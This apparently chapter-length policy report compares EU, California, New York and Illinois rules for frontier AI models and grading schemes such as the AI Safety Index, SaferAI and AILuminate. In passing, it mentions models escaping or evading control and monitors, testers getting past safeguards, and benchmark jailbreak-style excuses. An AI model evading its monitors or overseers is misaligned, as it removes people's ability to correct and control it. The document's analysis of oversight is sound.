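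### Four risks in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the whole EU market. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, lists four duties: testing the models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure.

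The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to fulfil these duties. Developers may sign it or show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more harmful
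- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large, sophisticated cyberattacks that a model makes possible
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights.

A fixed list of risks can make a developer assess one that it would otherwise leave out. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 but signed the Code that summer, so it must now give the EU an assessment of manipulation, which its own ratings don't cover.

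For each of the four risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. In cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra is already at Critical, the top tier of OpenAI's public scale, so OpenAI would need a higher one to follow the Code. It may have defined one in documents that only the regulator has seen.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

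Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they can choose the format. The Code gives three examples, which might look like this for one imaginary risk:

| Format | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Qualitative score | Moderate |
| Qualitative matrix | Probability unlikely, impact high |
| Quantitative matrix | 1% to 5% chance of €1 billion to €10 billion in damage |

Only the last format lets a reader calculate an expected loss, here between €10 million and €500 million. The range is wide, but a regulator could compare it with another company's, whereas two "moderate" scores from different companies might mean quite different things. The Code also allows probability distributions and other adequate formats, so a company that prefers to describe risk in words, as Anthropic does, can continue to do so.

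The signatory then decides whether each risk is acceptable and whether the overall risk is. The overall risk can be unacceptable even if each individual risk is acceptable. Suppose a signatory accepts up to a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe from each of the four risks and up to 2% overall. If each risk is at 0.8%, all four pass, but the overall chance is about 3.2% if they are independent, so the model fails. The Code does not prescribe a rule for combining the risks, but each signatory must describe and justify how it reaches the overall decision. A signatory that only checked the four risks separately would have to explain why that was enough.

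Signatories must also leave a safety margin to allow for models that improve after testing, tests that underestimate them, and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often omit this margin.

If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory may not go ahead until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's own policy, under which no rating blocks a release by itself. But the developer writes the criteria, so a company that tolerates more risk can approve a model that a more cautious company would hold back.

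### The confidential Model Report

Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. The signatory has to explain why the risks are acceptable and give the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For instance, Anthropic's rating for known weapons depended on its filters, so a Model Report with the same argument should list a gap in the filters as one such condition.

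The report also covers:

- the risk estimates, and how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities
- all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators
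- how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months

The random samples are especially useful because a developer that picked its own examples could show only the reassuring ones. A random sample gives an official some chance of noticing that a test was too easy or that a model had refused to try. Five samples are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour, but the AI Office can ask for more. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of trials, five random samples have about a 5% chance of including a case.

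The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Signatories normally send it by the day of release, but a signatory acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models, a signatory must update the report at least every six months unless an exception applies, such as when the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed. It must also update the report when something, which could be a near miss, seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risk.

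A signatory must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the safeguards. The signatory doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model that has already been through the process. This roughly means that the new model scores no higher on relevant tests and has no other known difference that adds material risk.

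Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the condition is met. Publishing a summary might help to assess the risk, because researchers could spot a mistake in it, but nobody can know that beforehand. A signatory that reads "necessary" narrowly could publish little, and the public would have trouble showing that it should have published more.

### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's list of signatories in September 2026 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Euronews (2025) quoted its complaint that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta still has to comply with the Act.

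The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reported that the AI Office would be able to enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones. On that timetable, the office had held its powers over new models for four months by December 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a guide from the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

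The AI Office also needs enough staff to read what it receives. The experts who led the drafting called for its safety unit to grow to 100 people, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to between five and 15 companies. But they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and a small unit would then have to divide its attention among many models far from the frontier.

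### What California requires

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model or a substantially modified version. The basic report contains the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law in full.

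Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and add four summaries to each transparency report. These cover the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments under its framework, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and other steps the developer took to follow the framework. The developer can put all of this in a system card.

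SB 53 covers fewer harms than the EU Code and leaves out manipulation. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition would therefore exclude an attack on a power grid in which a gang directed a model step by step, regardless of the number of deaths. It would also exclude a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each.

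The law has different rules for models that only a company's staff use. A large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Anthropic described its unreleased Model 2 in a public Risk Report, but another company could tell only the state about such a model.

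SB 53 allows developers to redact whatever is necessary from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must keep the original for five years, but SB 53 doesn't require them to give it to the state.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption could matter in a case like the gap in Anthropic's weapons filters, which the company didn't know about when it published its February Risk Report. If SB 53 covered the models involved, a court would have to consider whether it was reasonable for the company not to know.

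The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and a lawsuit might damage a developer's reputation more than its finances.

### One system card against the statute

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows what a detailed public document can and can't establish. The table compares it with the four summaries that SB 53 requires from large developers:

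| Required summary | What OpenAI published | What a reader can't check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic-risk assessments | Descriptions of tests for hacking, biology and self-improvement, with thresholds for some | Whether the thresholds mark the point of real danger |
| Results | A level for each hazard and scores on the main tests | The full records behind the scores |
| Involvement of outside evaluators | Findings from Irregular, SecureBio and the UK's AI Security Institute | Whether OpenAI left out anything they found |
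| Other steps under the framework | A summary of the Safeguards Report | The rest of that report, which OpenAI keeps internal |

All four items are included, in far more detail than the law requires. SB 53 sets no minimum length or level of detail, so a developer could probably comply with a page or two.

The card is strongest on results, because readers can see how Astra did on each biology test and question the decision to count refusals as correct answers. Its weakest area is safeguards, where readers mostly have to accept OpenAI's judgement.

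Escape from human control is one of the three kinds of catastrophe in SB 53, but OpenAI has no High or Critical level for a model that evades its monitors. SB 53 only requires a developer to summarise the assessments it made under its own framework, so a company whose framework barely covered loss of control could have very little to summarise.

Readers also can't tell from the required items whether SB 53 covers a model, because a developer doesn't have to publish how much computing power it used. The computing-power threshold could miss a dangerous model that a company trained more efficiently. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition, taking into account whether outsiders can verify which models it covers.

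### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) requires the same four summaries as SB 53 and has almost identical rules on redaction and false statements.

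New York's law differs from California's mainly by giving officials more control. A developer needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to report on internal use less often than every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million each. The office can also make rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, so New York could ask for more detail without a new law.

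Illinois copied much of this in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but also required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, if that is later. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's legislators considered requiring audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement from SB 53, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described as "very light-touch".

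The Illinois auditor must have technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. The auditor can see the unredacted versions of published documents. The audit report covers whether the developer substantially complied, where it fell short, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy.

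A compliance audit doesn't provide a second opinion on the risk. If a company's framework allowed it to release a model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, an auditor could find that the company had followed the framework perfectly. But the auditor also has to check compliance with the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and doing that properly would require comparing the published summary with the evidence behind it. An auditor who asked what share of conversations a company's filters covered might have found a gap like Anthropic's.

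### What regulators see and what the public sees

| | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Summary of the Model Report, if necessary | Four summaries for each model | Four summaries for each model | Four summaries, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report from 2028 |
| Government only | Full Model Report and framework | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | Internal-use summaries and incident reports |
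| Outside check | Independent testing, with exceptions | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 |

The EU arrangement resembles the UK risk register, which is the public version of a classified assessment. Officials can ask for the evidence behind a rating, but the public mostly has to trust that they did. For example, every signatory to the Code must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. If OpenAI followed the Code, the AI Office should have had a forecast of when a model would reach High in self-improvement, but OpenAI's public ratings didn't include that forecast.

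In the three states, the public sees closer to what the government sees. Even in Illinois, the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General receive a redacted audit report, so the auditor is the only outsider whom SB 315 entitles to see the unredacted documents.

A company will tell a regulator in confidence about a weakness that it could not safely publish, but outside researchers then can't find mistakes that officials miss. The Lewis review of the American reactor study was possible because critics could read the whole study as well as its reassuring summary. The Code partly makes up for the lack of outside scrutiny by requiring signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their models after release, usually including versions with the fewest safeguards. A signatory normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

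*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". This criticism is fair, because under SB 53 a company could truthfully report a high risk and release the model anyway. But requiring companies to publish their assessments at least gives customers, journalists and legislators something to object to.

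### An open or a standard format

California's SB 53 specifies which subjects a summary must cover but lets each company choose the scale, the tests and the wording. It therefore standardises very little, although legislators declared a need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" when they passed it.

One reason to leave the format open is that nobody yet knows the best way to measure these risks. Ziosi, who helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing frontier AI risk. Methods for anticipating misuse are especially immature, because what a model can do depends on the prompts, tools and other software that people combine with it. A form written in 2023 might have copied OpenAI's original four risk levels, two of which OpenAI dropped 16 months later.

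Companies also have good reasons to keep some details of a Model Report confidential. The report includes training methods and plans for the next six months, which would be useful to competitors. It may also describe how testers got past a safeguard, which could help someone do the same to a model already on sale. But neither is a reason for two companies to use different words for the same level of risk.

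The main argument for a standard format is that it would make companies' summaries easier to compare. None of the state laws would require OpenAI and Google DeepMind to ask the same questions about biology, for example. Illinois will require the four summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", but it hasn't specified common fields. Software could extract "very low" from one company's file and "High" from another's, but that wouldn't show which model was more dangerous.

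A standard format would also make omissions easier to see. If every summary had a line for the share of users that a safeguard covers, readers would notice if it were blank. In free text, a reader has to think of that fact before noticing that it is missing.

Standard tests with a fixed pass mark would be riskier, because companies could train models to barely pass, much as San Diego's restaurant scores clustered at 90 points. A form could avoid most of this problem by standardizing the questions and letting companies choose the tests. Companies might have to report the model version, the assessment date, the probability range that each rating represents, the risk with and without safeguards, and who did the testing. They could then adopt better tests each year, and readers could still compare their summaries.

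New York could try this first, since its new office can add publication requirements by rule. If the largest developers had to complete a form for New York, they would probably use it everywhere, because preparing a different summary for each state would cost more and expose any inconsistencies.

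## The AI Safety Index and other grades for companies

AI companies have no common reporting form yet, but outside groups grade them on common scales. The best known is the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts gives each company letter grades from A+ to F. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for action against catastrophic AI risks, has published four editions since November 2024. No company got above a C+ in the latest edition. SaferAI, a non-profit, grades only companies' written safety frameworks, but it publishes the weight of every criterion and the reason for every grade.

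### How 37 indicators become a letter

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers how a company is preparing for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, including its plans for keeping control of them.

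The institute's staff gather public documents, news reports, test results and companies' answers to a survey, and sort them into grading sheets. Seven outside experts read the sheets and give each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every expert grades every domain. The panel includes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

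The institute then converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' numbers to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. If three reviewers gave a company B, C+ and C for governance, its governance score would be the mean of 3.0, 2.3 and 2.0, which is 2.43.

The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, because the institute wants reviewers to emphasise whatever they consider most critical. This is reasonable, since one missing safeguard can matter more than several good policies, and a preset formula might not allow for that. But the institute acknowledges that discretion makes it harder to keep grades consistent. For example, military use became an indicator in 2026. Several companies seek defence work, including xAI and Mistral, but the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only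 in Anthropic's case.

The last column of the table shows what each company would get under the worst-category rule:

| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Published grade, July 2026 | Lowest domain grade, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
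| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

The index rounds scores down to the nearest letter grade. Anthropic's 2.66 earns a C+ (2.3), although it is only 0.04 below a B− (2.7). OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped by 0.03 to 2.28, just below the C+ cutoff. The institute's table lists OpenAI's grade as a C, but its text mistakenly calls it a C+.

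### What the average hides

Under the worst-category rule, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+ and Google DeepMind a D, which are their grades for existential safety. The other six companies would fail. Without the existential safety domain, Anthropic's average would be about 2.9, a B−.

Which rule is more useful depends on the reader. A government that wants to know whether any company is ready for an AI system that might escape control will learn more from the D+. An engineer choosing an employer may prefer the average, because the worst-category rule gives Meta and Mistral the same F although their averages are almost a full point apart.

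The low grades for existential safety partly reflect a demanding standard. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release for the previous edition, Russell says he wants proof that the yearly risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million. Rasmussen's team estimated about the same yearly chance of an accident at one reactor killing 1,000 or more people. No AI company has come close to such a proof. Russell said that companies instead admit the risk could be one in ten or even one in three.

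An average can also stay still while everything beneath it moves. Anthropic's overall score barely changed between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, and the July 2026 edition, but all six of its domain grades did:

| Domain | Indicators in 2026 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | 6 | B | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | C+ | B− |
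| Safety frameworks | 4 | C+ | B− |
| Existential safety | 4 | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B− | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | A− | B+ |
| Overall score | 37 | 2.67 | 2.66 |

The rise in Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks is surprising, because between the two editions the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also praised the framework for its detail and its provisions for outside review, which may explain the better grade. Even a grade for a single domain can therefore combine serious criticism with praise that outweighs it.

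### Good practice and dangerous models

The index grades how companies behave rather than estimating how much harm their models could do. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns its business readers that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform.

Suppose one company's model would cause 100 expected deaths a year without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 90% of them. A second company has no safeguards, but its model is much weaker and causes five expected deaths a year. The first company deserves the better grade for its practices, but its model still causes ten expected deaths a year, twice as many as the second company's.

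The real rankings could easily mislead in this way. Mistral came last with an F, but that doesn't show that its models are more dangerous than those of Anthropic, which came first. One of Anthropic's models had already found thousands of unknown software flaws, while Mistral was in the index partly because the institute wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

The domain for current harms comes closest to measuring results. Four of its nine indicators use scores from model safety tests, and another covers serious incidents. xAI failed this domain after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including minors. But the institute says the domain probably understates harm because it relies on tests and documented incidents, which miss effects such as damage to education or to users' ability to think for themselves.

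### Evidence that companies control

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The institute can't verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also struggles to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that just publishes little. The index omits some important practices. For instance, no indicator covers what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

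Openness can even count against a company. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing relates to its own staff's use of new models, and it disclosed that some testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess these risks earlier. A competitor that did the same without disclosing it would have avoided this criticism, though it might have lost marks for transparency.

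When a company publishes almost nothing, reviewers have to decide how to interpret the missing information. Some reviewers found little to evaluate about governance at the lowest-ranked companies, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there either.

Chinese companies pose a related problem, because they make fewer voluntary commitments and are subject to more binding rules. The institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law so that they don't mistake the effects of a different legal system for carelessness. It also says that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation, so the index partly measures what their government requires.

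The evidence for the 2026 edition ends on 3 June. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins during hacking tests, and in August it disclosed the missing filters on contractors' conversations, so neither disclosure could affect its grades.

### Who grades, and on what

The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, which may help reviewers be frank about companies they deal with professionally. But readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed, since three Cs average 2.0, the same as an A, a C and an F.

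This matters when scores are close to a boundary between grades. In the 2025 edition, each domain needed at least three reviewers. If three reviewers graded a domain in 2026 and one had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, its overall score would have been about 0.06 higher and it would have kept its C+.

The panel changes too. Two of the eight reviewers from December 2025 had left by the next edition, and one new reviewer had joined. The institute also added two indicators in 2026, for serious incidents and military use. DeepSeek's score fell from 1.02 to 0.47, perhaps because its practices got worse or because the new panel was stricter. The institute could help separate these causes by publishing the anonymized scores that the six returning reviewers gave each company in both editions.

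Two of the ten information-sharing indicators track whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement. The statement called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

There is a good case for the first of these, because the survey covers matters that companies seldom publish, such as how they handle whistleblowers. The second is harder to defend. A company could run excellent safety tests and still lose credit over a political disagreement, because it thinks a ban would be unwise or unenforceable.

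The effect is small but could change a ranking. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators in this domain equally, each would count for one sixtieth of the overall score, and going from F to A on one of them would add about 0.07 points. Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai had answered the survey, which Alibaba Cloud had not, and Cumming reports that Z.ai's chief executive had signed the statement. Nobody outside the panel can tell whether this decided the order, because reviewers chose their own weights and didn't publish them.

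The reviewers' own opinions can also affect the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several prominent members of the panel share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. If the reviewers are simply strict, every company's grade falls and the order stays the same. The order could change if they also favour companies whose leaders talk about catastrophe. One indicator credits leaders for publicly acknowledging extreme risks, and the reviewers criticised Mistral for consistently playing down such risks.

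### Mistral's objection

Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download and modify the models. It told Axios that the index penalises this approach. Mistral says that businesses using open models can add the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of those models is a check on a few powerful companies deciding in private what is safe.

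The complaint is partly right. One indicator grades companies on whether they prevent people from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and preventing this is very hard once people have their own copy of the model. Companies get no credit for publishing weights under any of the ten information-sharing indicators, even though outside researchers can learn a great deal from the weights.

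But most of what Mistral lacks is unrelated to open weights. It could publish a safety framework or a whistleblower policy, and it could have answered the survey. Its argument also covers only responsible customers, who may add safety controls to a model they have downloaded. Criminals will remove any it came with.

Mistral might also have documents that the reviewers never saw, because a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice can send its safety framework to the regulator without publishing it. The index would treat such a company as having no framework.

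### SaferAI's percentages

SaferAI grades a much narrower subject and uses a far more explicit method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully it addresses it, and firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

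The weights form a tree. Four dimensions count for a quarter of the total each, each dimension has weighted parts, and most parts divide again until they reach single criteria:

| Dimension (25% each) | Parts and their weights | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk identification | Known risks 40%, unknown risks 20%, risk modelling 40% | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% |
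| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance 35%, turning it into thresholds 65% | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards 50%, monitoring 50% | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% |
| Risk governance | Decision-making 25%, advice and challenge 20%, audit 20%, oversight 20%, culture 10%, transparency 5% | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% |
| Overall | | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% |

Anthropic's 26% for risk identification shows how the tree works. Anthropic scored 50% for covering the main risks in the research literature and 25% for explaining why it left others out. These two criteria have equal weight, so it scored 37.5% for known risks. It scored 0% for looking for unknown risks and 28.5% for risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could lead to harm. The dimension score is 0.4 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 28.5, or 26.4%. Anthropic's overall score of 34% is the average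 of its four dimension scores.

No company scored well. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, behind only Anthropic and OpenAI, and Cohere was last with 8%. None of the 12 companies defined its maximum acceptable risk as a probability combined with a severity. Nine scored zero on searching for kinds of risk not yet identified, and the other three scored 10% or less.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best mark achieved on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so the low scores aren't only due to criteria that nobody knows how to meet. The researchers caution, though, that some of the best passages come from companies with less advanced models, which may find it easier to promise safeguards because they face less pressure to carry them out.

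Explicit weights are still opinions, but readers can check them and object. Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, before the company dropped the unilateral pause. Whether a company will stop development when its safeguards fall short is one criterion, which counts for 25% × 65% × 20%, or 3.25% of the total. If Anthropic's mark on it fell from 50% to zero, the overall score would drop by about 1.6 points. That would put Anthropic behind OpenAI, but it is a small penalty for a change that an AI Safety Index reviewer thought had damaged the whole industry's frameworks.

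All 12 companies scored zero on another criterion, a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, which counts for less than 0.2% of the total score. SaferAI publishes all 780 marks with its reasoning, so readers who think this weight is too low can change it and recalculate the scores, which isn't possible with the AI Safety Index.

The two schemes rank some companies differently. SaferAI scored Meta's framework at 21% and Google DeepMind's at 20%, while the index's panel gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C−. SaferAI credited Meta for describing specific threats and marked Google DeepMind down for vague wording. It assesses only the framework, so good research and detailed system cards don't raise a company's score.

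Both schemes put Anthropic and OpenAI on top, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The institute takes its four safety-framework indicators from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence in 2026, although its own panel decided the grades. SaferAI also discloses a possible conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place.

SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, but can't tell whether the process is good or whether the company follows it. A company could earn marks for a clear danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no model would reach it. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

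### Whether companies have responded

There is little evidence that these grades have changed what companies do. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and Axios reports no example. He also pointed out that more than half of the companies now answer the survey, when at first hardly any were interested. But five companies answered in each of the last two editions, because Meta began to answer and xAI stopped.

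The change most likely to have resulted from the index is Anthropic's publication of its whistleblower policy. Anthropic shared details of the policy in the 2025 survey and promised to publish it soon. By the next edition, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two of the nine companies that had published one. The timing is consistent with the index having had an effect, though Anthropic may have planned to publish anyway. Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks since the first edition, but the institute itself links the recent round of new and revised frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States.

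Other changes went against the graders' advice. In December 2025, the institute told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their danger thresholds measurable, and seven months later it repeated the advice to all three. It also found that these companies and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during SaferAI's assessment, which lowered their marks on several criteria. Google DeepMind, for example, replaced the names of three internal safety bodies with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

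The grades might still have prevented something worse, but nobody has a good way to find out. In Los Angeles, restaurants still waiting for their grades served as a comparison group. The institute grades nearly all the leading AI companies at once, which leaves few similar companies to compare them with.

Companies can also raise their grades without making any model safer. The web version of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists ways for each company to improve its score "with relatively modest effort". Some, such as stronger protection for whistleblowers, would be valuable. But publishing a framework is much easier than delaying a model, and a company that takes only the easy steps could still move up a grade.

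## Grades computed from AI safety tests

For the AI Safety Index, experts read about companies and judge them. Two other schemes send thousands of requests to the models, score the answers automatically and calculate a grade. AILuminate grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent. The Systemic Risk Index gives letter grades from F− to A+ for the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice names. Both schemes average across hazards, so a good overall grade can hide a serious weakness. They also mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is only one part of catastrophic risk.

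### AILuminate's hazards, prompts and judges

MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics that runs standard tests of AI systems, launched AILuminate in December 2024, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). It covers 12 hazards:

| Group | Hazards |
| --- | --- |
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
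| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property |
| Dependent on context | Sexual content, specialised advice |

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how version 1.0 of the benchmark works. Contractors wrote 1,000 official prompts (requests to the chatbot) for each hazard. Some are direct requests for harmful help, and others add a simple excuse, such as a claim to be an AI safety researcher. Each test consists of one prompt and one answer. MLCommons keeps the 12,000 official prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them, and offers a separate practice set.

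An answer counts as a violation if it breaks a written rule for its hazard. For example, a chatbot may explain what nerve gas is but may not help someone make it. In the specialised advice category, an answer is a violation if it gives medical, legal, financial or electoral advice without a disclaimer.

A group of language models judges the answers, because people could not read them all for every new system. MLCommons trained some of these models on answers that human raters had labelled, with three raters per answer. It doesn't reveal which models it uses or how it combines their judgments, because a developer who knew could build the same models into its product as a filter, and the product could then get a perfect score without being perfectly safe.

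### Grades relative to a reference system

A system's score is the percentage of its answers that are violations. MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference system. To set the reference, it finds the two safest small models that anyone can download, and takes the worse of their two scores. The last column of the table assumes a reference score of 4%:

| Grade | Rule | Violations allowed |
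| --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% violations | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference score | Up to 2% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score | 2% to 6% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference score | 6% to 12% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference score | 12% or more |

Only Excellent has a fixed standard. A system with 5% violations is Good in this example, but if small models improve and the reference score falls to 2%, the same system becomes Fair. This pushes developers to keep up, much as Euro NCAP pushes carmakers by making its tests tougher. But a buyer who sees only "Good" doesn't learn how often the system gives a dangerous answer.

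A weak reference can make the grades too generous. In a draft Chinese version, MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a system could give violating answers to 89% of the weapons prompts and still be graded Good on that hazard. Because the reference score was about 60%, a grade of Poor would have required violating answers to more than 100% of the prompts, so a system that gave violating answers to all of them would have been graded Fair. MLCommons labels this version a work in progress and does not name the systems it tested.

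The overall grade uses the same bands but pools the answers for all 12 hazards. Each hazard has 1,000 prompts, so the overall score is the average of the 12 hazard scores. Suppose the reference score is 4% on every hazard, and a system gives violating answers to 20% of the weapons prompts and to none of the others. Its weapons score is five times the reference, so it is graded Poor on weapons. Its overall score is 20% ÷ 12, or about 1.7%, so its overall grade is Very Good, whereas the worst-category rule would have made it Poor.

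Pooling also gives every violation the same weight. Omitting the disclaimer from an answer about when the polls open counts as much as giving instructions for making nerve gas.

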